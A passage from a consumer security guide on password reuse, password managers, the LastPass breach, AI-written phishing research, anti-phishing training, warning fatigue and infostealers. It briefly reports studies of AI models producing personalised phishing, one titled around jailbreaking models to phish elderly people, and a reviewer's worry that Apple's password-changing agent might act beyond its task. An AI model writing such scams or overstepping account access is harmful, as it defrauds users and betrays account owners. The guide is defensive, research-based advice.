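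### Why more breaches make reuse riskier

Suppose, for illustration, that somebody uses the same password on 50 sites, and each site has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 64%. If attackers' use of AI to find exploits at scale doubled the risk for each site to 4%, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%.

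The table also gives the average number of accounts exposed in a year, assuming the thief recovers the password from any leak and can then open every account that shares it.

| Yearly chance of a leak at each site | Chance of at least one leak | Accounts exposed with one shared password | Accounts exposed with unique passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 32 | 1 |
| 4% | 87% | 44 | 2 |

Unique passwords save about 31 accounts a year at the lower risk and about 42 at the higher risk. They can't prevent the leaks, but they limit the damage from each leak to one account.

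Real losses would be smaller, because second factors block many of these logins and thieves don't recover every password. Leaks also tend to cluster, since a flaw like PHP2Shell affects many sites at once. For the same average risk, clustering makes a year with no leaks more likely and a bad year worse.

Small changes to a reused password don't help much. If a thief sees that someone's password for one shop ends in the shop's name, the password for another shop is easy to guess, and a program can try such variations automatically.

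### How often people reuse passwords, and whether managers help

*A Large-Scale Study of Web Password Habits* (Florêncio and Herley, 2007), the largest early measurement, followed about half a million people who had installed a browser toolbar. The average person had about 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, and used each password on about four sites. People have many more accounts now, so remembering a separate password for each would be even harder.

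*Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing with Password Breach Alerting* (Thomas, Pullman, Yeo and colleagues, 2019) describes a Chrome extension from Google researchers that warned people when they logged in with a username and password that had already leaked. Among nearly 670,000 users, 1.5% of 21 million logins used a leaked combination. Only 26% of the warnings led to a new password, even though people who install a security extension are probably more careful than average.

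Many people who use a password manager didn't seek one out. *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption* (Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,000 American consumers in which the managers built in by Google and Apple had 55% of the market, up from 15% in 2021. This growth doesn't necessarily mean that people reuse passwords less, because a browser will save the same weak password for 50 sites.

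*Better Managed Than Memorized?* (Lyastani, Schilling, Fahl and colleagues, 2018) recorded the strength and reuse of the real passwords that 170 people entered in their browsers. People had stronger and more varied passwords when their manager also generated them. Chrome's autofill, which at the time mostly stored whatever people had typed, didn't reduce reuse and seems to have made it worse. The people who chose a password generator may have already cared more about security, so the generator may not explain all of the difference.

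In interviews with 30 people for *Why People (Don't) Use Password Managers Effectively*, Pearman, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2019) also found that people with built-in managers mainly wanted convenience, while those who had installed a separate one were more concerned about security. Browsers now suggest random passwords for new accounts, which should help, but they leave old passwords unchanged. Importing 80 reused passwords into a manager saves some typing but gives no extra protection against credential stuffing.

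### How a manager stores and fills passwords

A manager keeps its passwords in an encrypted file called a vault. In a typical manager that syncs through the maker's servers:

1. The owner types the master password on their own device. The software hashes it many thousands of times to produce an encryption key. This takes the owner a moment, but a thief has to repeat it for every guess.
2. The device encrypts the vault with that key, or with a second, random key that the first one unlocks.
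3. The device hashes the key once more and sends the result to the company as proof of identity. The company can't work backwards from it to the key or the master password.
4. The company stores the encrypted vault and sends copies to the owner's other devices, which decrypt it themselves.

Password managers also generate passwords, and length matters more than the choice of symbols. Oesch and Ruoti (2019), in *That Was Then, This Is Now*, tested 13 managers and found that short random passwords are occasionally weak. One eight-character example was "d@rKn3s5", which a guessing program would try early. At 16 characters or more, a weak result is too unlikely to worry about.

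A chatbot is a poor source of passwords. Language models produce likely text, so their passwords follow patterns that someone else can reproduce. The podcast Security Now!, in *Password Leakage* (2026), warned listeners against using chatbot-generated passwords for this reason.

A password manager saves each password with the address of its site and offers to fill it in only there. On a fake bank page, it finds no match and leaves the form empty. A passkey protects better because its owner has nothing to type, whereas someone with a password manager can still paste the password into the fake page. An unexpectedly empty form is a good reason to check the address before pasting the password.

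### The LastPass theft and its victims

Critics object that a password manager turns many small risks into one large one. *MFDPG* (2023), which proposes a manager that stores no secrets, argues that keeping vaults in the cloud may make a manager a net liability for some users. The best evidence for this is the 2022 theft from LastPass, one of the most popular managers.

The ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) describes how the LastPass breach happened. In August 2022, an intruder got into a developer's laptop and copied source code that contained an encrypted key to the company's backups. Only four senior employees could decrypt that key, and they kept the means to do so in their own LastPass vaults. One of them was running an outdated version of Plex, a media streaming program, on a home computer. The intruder used a known flaw in Plex to install a keylogger, captured the employee's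 master password and got past the second factor with a stolen cookie.

The intruder then spent about a month downloading the backups. The backups held roughly 30 million vaults, according to *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs. The intruder could immediately read customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and the web addresses saved in the vaults. The passwords and notes remained encrypted, so the intruder had to guess each master password to read them.

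At an illustrative rate of a million guesses a second, the thief would guess any master password among the billion most likely ones within 17 minutes. Guessing five words chosen at random from a list of 7,776 would take about 450,000 years on average. LastPass has since raised its default from 100,100 rounds of hashing to 600,000, which makes guessing six times slower, but the thief would still guess the poor master password in less than two hours. AI can help a thief put likely guesses first, but that doesn't help against words chosen at random.

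Thieves appear to have concentrated on cryptocurrency. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that researchers studied dozens of people who had each lost six-figure sums and found no sign of the hijacked email accounts or SIM swaps that usually come before such thefts. All the victims had stored a seed phrase, the secret that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, in LastPass's notes. Many had fairly simple master passwords and old accounts that LastPass had never moved to stronger settings. TRM Labs traced more than $35 million in stolen cryptocurrency, and the thefts continued into late 2025.

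US investigators also connected the vaults to a $150 million theft in January 2024. LastPass said it had seen no conclusive evidence linking any of the thefts to its breach, and the ICO found no evidence in its investigation that anyone had read the vaults' encrypted contents. The evidence for a link is circumstantial, but without one it is hard to explain why the victims had LastPass in common.

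These victims would have been better off keeping their seed phrases on paper in a safe than in an online vault. Relying on memory would not necessarily have been better for LastPass's other customers, because most would have reused passwords and been exposed to a leak at any of their sites. Customers with strong master passwords lost some privacy but probably none of their passwords.

After such a theft, the owner has to change the passwords inside the vault, starting with the most valuable accounts, and move any cryptocurrency to a wallet with a new seed phrase. Changing the master password doesn't protect the stolen copy, which still opens with the old one. A second factor doesn't protect it either, because the thief already has the copy and doesn't need to log in.

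### Flaws that researchers found in 2025 and 2026

LastPass and its competitors advertise "zero knowledge" encryption, meaning that even the company can't read its customers' vaults. Scarlata and colleagues tested what would happen if an attacker took over the company's servers and changed how they behaved. They found 12 attacks on Bitwarden, seven on LastPass and six on Dashlane. Most of these attacks could reveal passwords.

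In one attack, the malicious server exploits the small website icons that managers display next to each entry. The manager decrypts the site's address and sends it to the server to request the icon. Bitwarden and LastPass encrypted several parts of an entry with the same key, so the server could put the encrypted password where the address belonged. The next time the owner opened the vault, the manager would decrypt the password and send it to the server as if it were an address.

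To do this, an attacker has to control the server while people are using it; a stolen copy of the vaults isn't enough. Most of the attacks also require the vault's owner to do something, such as log in or join a shared account. Some of the attacks on Dashlane would take months. Scarlata and colleagues don't expect attackers to target most users this way, though they think people at high risk could be in real danger.

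Security Now! told listeners that the findings were no emergency, which seems right. It also said that the companies had fixed the problems, but this was only partly true. When the researchers wrote their paper, Bitwarden had fixed several flaws and was working on others, and LastPass had fixed the icon attack. Dashlane had dropped the old encryption method behind four of its six flaws but did not plan to fix the other two.

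The researchers say most of the flaws are not technically deep, yet years of audits had missed them. AI agents may well find more like these, which is a reason to choose a password manager whose maker publishes outside audits and fixes flaws quickly. Abandoning password managers would make sense only if attackers took over their servers more often than ordinary websites leaked data, and there is no sign of that.

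An attack that Marek Tóth discovered in August 2025 required much less of the attacker. Tóth tested the browser extensions of 11 popular managers, according to the abstract of *Browser Extension Clickjacking* (DEF CON, 2025). A malicious page could make the extension's autofill menu invisible and place it over something people click without thinking, such as a cookie notice. The user would then click the menu unknowingly, and the manager would fill its stored data into a hidden form.

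Tóth warned that one click on an attacker's site could expose card details, personal data and logins, including one-time codes (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Card details were the easiest to steal because managers fill them in on any site. To steal a login, the attacker generally also needed a way to run code at the real site's address, because the manager checked that the address matched the saved login.

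Several makers had fixed their extensions by the time of Tóth's talk, and Bitwarden followed that month. People can reduce the remaining risk by keeping the extension updated and setting the browser to activate it only when they click its icon. Typing card numbers by hand would have avoided this attack, so leaving cards out of the manager is a reasonable precaution. Typing passwords by hand is less sensible, because it loses the address check that protects against fake login pages.

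### Choosing a manager

| Type | Main advantage | Main drawback | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in, such as Apple's or Google's | Free and already on the device | Works less well on other companies' devices | People who mostly use one company's products |
| Separate, such as Bitwarden or 1Password | Works on almost any device | One more company to trust, and sometimes a fee | People with a mixture of devices |
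| Offline, such as KeePassXC | No company holds the vault | The owner has to copy and back up the file | People who are comfortable managing files |
| Paper notebook | Nobody can steal it over the internet | No address check, and no copy after a fire | People who would otherwise reuse passwords |

Apple's built-in password manager is end-to-end encrypted, so only the owner's devices can read the passwords. EFF points out that Google's is not, unless the owner enables on-device encryption in the settings. Enabling it is worthwhile, but the owner then has to keep a way to recover the passwords, because Google can no longer help with that.

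An offline vault would have been safe from the LastPass theft and from a malicious server. If somebody copies the vault file, its security still depends on the master password. A person who keeps the only copy on a laptop can also lose every password by losing the laptop. None of these managers can fully protect an unlocked vault from malware on the same device.

The differences between password managers are small compared with the difference between using one and reusing passwords. The ICO still encouraged people to use password managers after fining LastPass, according to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach exposed 1.6 million users*.

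### Setting one up

The first four steps take about an hour, and the rest can happen gradually.

1. Create the master password. Five or six words picked by dice or by the manager's own generator are strong and fairly easy to remember. Words from a favourite song are much easier to guess. The master password shouldn't be used anywhere else. Built-in managers usually rely on the device's passcode and the Apple or Google account instead, so those need to be strong.
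2. Prepare for recovery. Most makers of separate managers can't reset a forgotten master password for an individual. The owner should write it down, together with any recovery code, and keep the paper somewhere safe at home. Some managers also let a trusted relative request access in an emergency.
3. Add a passkey or another second factor to the manager's account, and keep its backup codes outside the vault.
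4. Import the passwords that browsers have already saved. The export file is usually unencrypted, so the owner should delete it straight afterwards and empty the recycle bin. It also helps to stop the old browser from saving passwords, so that new ones don't end up in two places.
5. Replace reused passwords, starting with email and the other accounts that most need a passkey. Any account that shares a password with a breached site comes next. The rest can wait until the owner next signs in.
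6. Turn on warnings about leaked passwords. Parvez (2026), in *How iOS can warn you when one of your passwords shows up*, describes Apple's version, and most other managers have something similar.

Many password managers can also produce the one-time codes used as a second factor. This is convenient, but an intruder who opens the vault gets both the password and the code. For email and banking, it's safer to keep the codes in a separate app or use a passkey on a hardware key.

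### Letting AI change old passwords

Replacing old passwords is the most tedious part, because each site puts the setting in a different place. Apple (2026) announced in June that its Passwords app would automate this. After one tap, an AI agent would use the Safari browser to sign in to each site, find the right page and replace a weak or leaked password with a strong one.

The feature performed poorly in early tests. Tsai (2026), in *Agentic Password Updates*, quotes two reviewers from the Apple news site Six Colors who tried test versions. It changed five of 18 passwords for Dan Moren, and Jason Snell put the success rate at about 8%. Miller (2026) reports in *Apple says two iOS 27 features aren't coming until a 'future software update'* that Apple left the feature out of the September release of iOS 27 and said it would arrive in a later update.

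Low success rates are annoying but mostly harmless if the agent just gives up. It would be worse if the agent changed a password and the app failed to save the new one, because the owner would be locked out until they reset it by email. Tsai also worries that an agent signed in to someone's account might do something other than change the password. In *Apple's Passwords app will soon let you automatically update passwords*, Freedom of the Press Foundation says it is too early to judge the feature, but welcomes the attempt because changing old passwords is such a hassle.

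If Apple can make it reliable, the feature could most help people who would never change 80 passwords themselves. They should still change the passwords for email and the Apple account by hand, because they would need those accounts to recover from the agent's mistakes. It also makes sense to try the agent on a few unimportant accounts first and check that the new passwords work.

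## Recognising phishing and responding to security warnings

Password managers and passkeys can't stop someone from sending money to a criminal or running a harmful program. People mostly have to notice these attacks themselves, and they often don't, even after training. AI can now tailor a message to its recipient for a few cents. Confirming a request through another channel is therefore safer than judging whether the message looks genuine.

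### How well AI-written phishing works

Traditional advice tells people to look for spelling mistakes, clumsy greetings and irrelevant offers. AI models rarely make such mistakes, and they can research the recipient first. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that looked up each target online, wrote a personalised email and sent it. The study recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and divided them at random into four groups. One of these, the control group, got an ordinary phishing email.

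The automated emails did as well as those from human experts, with 54% of recipients clicking the link, compared with 12% in the control group. But each group had only about 25 people, so only about three people in the control group clicked. The human experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each email to its recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues later published the same click rates in a journal paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

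In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 university employees. Given only an email address, their system searched the web for the owner, summarised what it found and wrote a personalised email. It used freely available models on a single graphics card. For comparison, a researcher personalised 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The table shows the share of people who clicked in both experiments.

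| Type of email | 101 people, 2024 | 7,741 people, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, from a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, from AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised by a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |

In the larger experiment, the AI did less than half as well as the human. This may be because the models were small and read only the first five search results. Stronger models would probably narrow the gap.

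Personalised AI emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones, but this difference probably overstates the effect of personalisation. The system could tailor emails only for employees with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees with none. Among employees with public information, between 5.6% and 7.6% clicked on generic AI emails, although these comparison groups had only about 100 people each.

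The conditions also differed from ordinary life. The university had told its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have made them more careful, but its spam filter let every email through.

The biggest change is in cost. Each AI email cost about three cents, so a click cost roughly 30 cents. The human spent seven minutes on each email and had a 24% click rate, so each click took almost half an hour of skilled work. That effort was always worthwhile for criminals targeting a company's finance director, but AI makes it affordable to personalise messages to almost anyone.

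Older people lose the most money to reported fraud, so *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on senior volunteers in California. The researchers sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked at least once. The experiment had no human-written emails for comparison and no younger group, so it can't show that AI made the emails more effective or that older people are easier to fool. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails. One who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

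A person who clicks a phishing link still has to enter a password or do something else harmful before they lose anything, but the click shows that the message seemed plausible enough to act on. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured plausibility directly by asking people to rate emails that an AI had built from public social media posts. They rated these as more realistic than real phishing emails (4.17 against 3.77). The more personal an AI email seemed, the less suspicious people found it. Personal details used to be some evidence that a sender was genuine, and people still seem to treat them that way.

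Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A model can evidently talk people into parting with money, and a criminal can run many such conversations at once. But a scammer posing as somebody's bank also has to keep up a false identity, get past the bank's checks and collect the money without being caught. The experiment didn't test how much AI helps with those tasks.

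### Texts, calls and cloned voices

People may be easier to deceive by phone than by email. Verizon found that the median click rate in companies' phishing simulations was 40% higher by voice and text message than by email. Keepnet, which sells such simulations, quotes the underlying rates as 1.4% by email and close to 2% by phone, a difference of only about 0.6 percentage points. Verizon's data included only 35 campaigns that didn't use email.

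There is little evidence that AI writes better scam texts than people do. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people judged messages tailored to them and said they would click on 28.0% of those written by the AI model GPT-4 and 21.3% of those written by humans. With so few participants, the true difference could be anything from a small advantage for the humans to a large one for the AI. Messages about jobs tempted people most.

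Voice cloning is more worrying, because many people trust a familiar voice more than any text. A model learns to imitate someone's voice from a short recording, such as a video on social media, and can then say anything in that voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

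Practice doesn't seem to make people much better at recognising fake voices. Mai, Bray, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, played real and artificial speech to 529 people, who spotted 73% of the fakes. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly, and the technology has improved since. The participants were also listening carefully for fakes, which a parent is less likely to do when their child seems to be calling from a police station.

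None of these experiments measured how often a cloned voice gets money out of people, but they show that listening for a robotic tone is a poor defence.

### Whether anti-phishing training works

Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Three large trials have tested whether this or similar training makes people safer.

| | Logistics and finance company | Hospital system | Financial technology firm |
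|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | More than 14,000 | 19,789 | 12,511 |
| Length | 15 months | 8 months | About 5 months |
| Test emails per person | Up to 8 | Up to 8 | 1 |
| Training | Optional web page after a failed test | Web page after a failed test, in four versions | Compulsory videos, with or without exercises |
| Clicks after training | Higher | 1.7 percentage points lower | No significant change |

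Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, describe the first trial. Half of the employees saw a training page whenever they failed a test. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087 times. The trained half also more often did things that would have caused real harm, such as entering a password. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe. They may have thought the company had caught a real attack and would catch the next one too.

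*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes the hospital trial, which randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking a phishing link. The training helped a little, but which email employees received mattered far more. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

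This is partly because few people read the lesson. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The hospital's compulsory yearly course didn't seem to help either, since employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

The training effect found in the hospital study would reduce one person's risk only slightly. For example, someone who gets 100 convincing phishing messages a year and falls for 1% of them has about a 63% chance of falling for at least one. Ho and colleagues estimated that training made a person 9.5% less likely to fail a given test. If training reduced the 1% rate by the same proportion, the yearly chance would fall to about 60%.

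In the third trial, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) graded the difficulty of each phishing email on a NIST scale that counts visible mistakes and considers how well the email fits the recipient's work. The click rate rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones. AI removes mistakes and improves the fit, so criminals can send hard emails where they once sent easy ones. Training made no clear difference at any level of difficulty.

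Companies that sell training report much better results. KnowBe4 (2025) announced that a year of training cut the share of employees who fall for simulated phishing from 33.1% to 4.1%, a fall of 86%. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of training from everything else that changed. At the hospital, a company that tested employees with the vacation email first and the Outlook email last would have recorded a 94% fall even if nobody had learned anything.

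There are better arguments for training. Proofpoint, whose training the hospital used, says the disappointing results were predictable from research on learning, which suggests that better lessons might work. The hospital trial gives this some support, because employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who were offered one and didn't finish. But the people who finished may already have been more careful, and most people didn't finish. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) presents experts' views on why many programmes fail to change behaviour and how to measure them better.

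The choice of measure matters because a company benefits when employees report phishing, even if some of their colleagues click. Sophos' *phake phishing phundamental or pholly* repeats the criticism that the hospital trial looked only at clicks. The main evidence on reporting is an earlier Verizon finding, quoted by DomainTools, that users with recent training reported about 21% of simulated phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5%.

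That would be a large benefit if training caused it, but this wasn't a randomised trial. Rozema and Davis did assign training at random and found no significant effect on reporting. Their untrained group had only 462 people, so they could have missed a modest improvement, but probably not a fourfold one.

Reporting phishing emails works. Lain and colleagues estimated that if phishing emails reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, somebody would very probably report one within five minutes. The company could then remove the other emails. But Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click in only 36% to 55% of cases.

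People at home have no security team to warn, but they can use the "report phishing" button in their email program, which helps improve the provider's filters. Anyone who has already entered a password should change it before reporting the email.

Regular reminders may be the useful part of training. Lain and colleagues' follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), concluded that training works by reminding people of the threat, since few of them read the material. It describes phishing as a problem of attention rather than knowledge, even among the employees who fall for it most. People who type a password into a strange page usually know they shouldn't, but they're in a hurry, so another lesson about spelling mistakes won't stop them.

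### Why people ignore warnings

A warning can catch people's attention at the right moment, if they haven't learned to ignore it. In Lain and colleagues' trial, some employees saw a notice above each test email advising them to be careful. Employees without a notice clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those with a short notice and 1,289 times for those with a detailed one that listed the reasons for suspicion. If the groups were about the same size, the notices prevented around two-thirds of the clicks. The difference between the short and detailed notices was not significant.

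The company put these notices only on its own fake phishing emails, so the notices were always right. Employees may have learned that a notice meant a test. A real email filter can't be that accurate, and its notices probably work less well.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. The table shows how often people continued to the site after seeing each kind.

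| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People obeyed malware and phishing warnings more than three-quarters of the time, which contradicts the common belief that nobody reads them. They were much less likely to obey certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a site's identity. Browsers have changed a lot since 2013, so the exact rates are out of date, but the difference between the kinds of warning is still useful to know.

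Certificate warnings are often false alarms. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer et al., 2017) examined more than 300 million certificate errors in Chrome. Many had harmless causes, and more than half came from the user's own device or network, for example because the computer's clock was wrong. Someone who has clicked through 20 of these warnings without harm has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, but a real attack on the connection can produce the same warning.

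People pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it. This effect, called habituation, starts almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan, Jenkins and colleagues (2015) showed repeated warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance each time held people's attention better.

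Because a drop in brain activity doesn't prove that people will do something dangerous, Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018) added a field experiment for *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. For three weeks, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions some apps requested. They heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower for people whose warnings changed appearance. The researchers also scanned people's brains over five days and found that attention partly recovered overnight, so showing fewer warnings should help as well.

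Other redesigns make the safe choice easier. Felt, Ainslie, Reeder and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tried to write a certificate warning for Chrome that people would understand. They failed, but nearly 30% more of all users stayed off the site, because the new design made the safe button prominent and the risky option hard to find. Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, tested email warnings on 701 people. Warnings beside the suspicious link worked better than a banner at the top of the email. The best design disabled the link, so people had to go through the warning to open it.

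Only browser and email companies can make these improvements. Users can at least avoid some unnecessary alerts, for example by refusing notifications from websites and correcting a device's clock if certificate warnings appear on many sites at once.

### Why most warnings can be wrong even if the detector is good

AI could replace crude filters with filters that analyse an email's meaning, but false alarms would remain a problem because most emails are harmless. In an illustrative inbox of 1,000 emails, 10 are phishing and 990 are genuine. A detector that catches nine of the 10 phishing emails also flags some of the genuine ones by mistake. The table shows how much the detector's usefulness depends on the rate of these false alarms.

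| Genuine emails flagged by mistake | False alarms | Correct warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | about 10 | 9 | about 47% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 9 | about 90% |

In the first row, the owner sees 11 false warnings for every correct one, even though the detector classifies about 90% of all emails correctly. After a week of this, most people would ignore the warnings, including the nine correct ones.

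*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o caught 88.9% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 10.0% of genuine ones. Only 32% of its warnings were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 caught the same share with fewer false alarms, so 67% of its warnings were correct. However, it wrongly flagged 30.6% of genuine emails in Bangla, so people who don't write in English may get many more false alarms.

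These models are more than a year old, and the published percentages could have come from a test with as few as nine phishing emails, so the exact figures mean little. About 5% of the test emails were phishing. In an inbox where phishing was rarer, an even smaller share of the warnings would be correct.

In a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails with no false alarms, but the test included only 18 genuine emails. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine email in 10 would still have about a 15% chance of getting all 18 right.

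Better models will reduce both kinds of error, but attackers can run the same models. Heiding and Lermen point out that a criminal can keep rewriting an email until the detector accepts it. Their more basic objection is that a malicious message and a genuine one can contain exactly the same words. Neither a person nor a model can tell from the text alone whether "Your invoice is attached" came from a plumber or from someone pretending to be the plumber.

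A warning can be worth acting on even if it's probably wrong. Suppose a notice on an email is correct only 8% of the time. Opening the bank's app to check still takes just a minute, while a stolen bank login could cost thousands. It makes sense to check a doubtful warning another way, without first deciding whether to believe it. A full-page browser warning about phishing or malware deserves more trust, and people should leave the site. For a certificate warning, it is reasonable to check the device's clock and, on hotel Wi-Fi, to sign in to the network. If the warning remains, it is reasonable to leave the site and try again later.

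### What to do when a message looks genuine

The safest habits don't depend on how a message looks, so they work equally well whether it is clumsy or perfect. Most have little direct evidence behind them, and the case for them rests mainly on how the attacks work. Researchers have run large trials of training people to spot fakes, but there seem to be no comparable trials of teaching them to call back or use a code word.

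The most useful habit is to reach a site by a known route instead of through a link in a message. If a message reports a problem with a bank account or a parcel, the recipient can ignore the link and open the company's app or a saved bookmark. A real problem will normally show up there too. Searching for the company's name is less safe, because criminals buy adverts that appear above the real result. Some links are hard to avoid, such as those in password-reset emails, but they are fine if the person requested the email a moment ago.

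For phone calls, the equivalent is to hang up and call back on a number from a bank card, an old bill or the phone's contacts. Criminals can fake the number on the screen, so it doesn't show who is calling. In Britain, people can also dial 159 to reach most large banks. A real bank employee will not mind being called back. A criminal will usually insist that there isn't time, and that pressure is a better warning sign than anything about the voice.

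The second channel used to check a message has to be independent of the first. A reply to a suspicious email only reaches whoever sent it, and a criminal who has taken over a friend's messaging account can answer as the friend. In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee had been suspicious of the original message, but the call removed the doubt. Calling one of those colleagues on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud.

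In December 2024, the FBI recommended that families agree on a code word for emergencies. A relative who calls in distress and asks for money has to give the word. It should be something nobody could find on social media, and the family should choose it in person rather than in a group chat that an intruder might read. There's no good evidence on how often frightened people remember to ask for the word, or how often the real relative forgets it.

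Calling the relative back is therefore the better first step, and the code word is useful when they don't answer. A question that only the real person could answer may also work. In 2024, a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

People should also refuse any instruction to paste a command into their computer. In a trick often called ClickFix, a web page pretends to check that the visitor is human or to fix an error, and tells them to copy and run a command that installs malware. Because the visitor runs the command themselves, some protections that would block an ordinary download may not apply.

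Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* lists this trick as the most common way in, accounting for 47% of the attacks that the company's Defender Experts team notified customers about. The rule is easy to follow because no genuine site needs visitors to run a command to prove they are human. Programmers sometimes have to paste commands, but they can copy them from a tool's official documentation.

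People should let software check sites for them wherever possible. Passkeys, which don't work on fake sites, have the best evidence of the measures here, including the failed attack on Cloudflare. Browser warnings about malware and phishing are also worth keeping on, but browsers can't detect a fake site that appeared ten minutes ago, so the absence of a warning doesn't mean a site is safe.

Hiding personal information is less promising. In the university experiment, employees with the most public information clicked on only 6.3% of the personalised emails, while those with the least clicked on 12.7%. The researchers suspect that the models wrote vaguer emails when they had more material. People with long public profiles may also be more used to being contacted by strangers. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the experiment, recommends making it harder to connect personal details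 online. The system could not personalise an email to someone about whom it found nothing, but deleting only part of an online profile may not help, and better models will probably make good use of whatever is left.

No software can check a payment that the user has decided to make, so a delay helps when the sum is large. Someone might decide that, for any request above a certain amount, they will wait until at least the next day and tell one other person before sending the money. Banks can impose a delay more reliably than their customers can, as the retired physician found when his bank declined the payment.

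## Limiting the damage when a device or service is compromised

Some attacks succeed despite every precaution, such as when someone in the house runs a malicious program or attackers steal a company's customer records. The victim can still limit how much the attacker gets and how long the stolen information stays useful. Most of the measures below work regardless of how the attacker got in, so they become more valuable if AI leads to more break-ins.

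### How infostealers reach a computer

Infostealers usually get onto a computer because someone installs them. *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) analysed 53,896 infostealer logs from the summer of 2025. Each log contains the data the malware took from one device, and it often shows what the victim had just downloaded. Victims typically thought they were getting cracked software (paid programs altered to run without a licence), game cheats or other useful tools. The most common lure was KMS tools, which activate Microsoft products without payment, followed by add-ons for Grand Theft Auto.

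The download page for a fake crack often tells people to turn off their antivirus first. The instruction seems plausible because antivirus programs also flag many genuine cracks. The attack doesn't rely on a software flaw, so a fully updated computer is still vulnerable.

Fake software campaigns got more than 60% of their victims within the first ten days, so a warning about a particular download comes too late for most victims. Avoiding all cracked software and game cheats protects people from the first day. Advertised downloads are risky too. BugsToday's *JSCeal Doesn't Need Your Google Password. It Steals the Session Instead* (2026) warns against getting trading software from adverts, even when the installer carries a familiar brand.

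Many of the lures involve games that children play, such as Roblox and Fortnite. A child who installs a cheat on the family computer can expose a parent's bank login. Giving the child a separate account without administrator rights helps, because a program running in one account normally can't read another account's browser files.

Criminals have shared more than 110 million logs over the past five years, according to Ruellan, whose employer, Flare, sells monitoring of these markets. NordVPN, which also sells security products, estimated that criminals collected 52.4 billion browser cookies in a year (Kantra, 2026). That figure is a poor measure of the number of victims, since one browser can hold thousands of cookies and most of them don't keep anyone signed in.

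### Why a stolen cookie works even after a passkey login

A website can't ask for a passkey every time someone opens a page, so after login it gives the browser a session cookie, which the browser sends back with each request. The site treats whoever sends the cookie as the person who logged in. Security researcher Scott Helme explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that a thief can therefore load the cookie into another browser without defeating the passkey.

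Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* points out that stolen cookies keep working after the malware is removed. They stop working when they expire or the service ends the session, which can take months if nobody intervenes.

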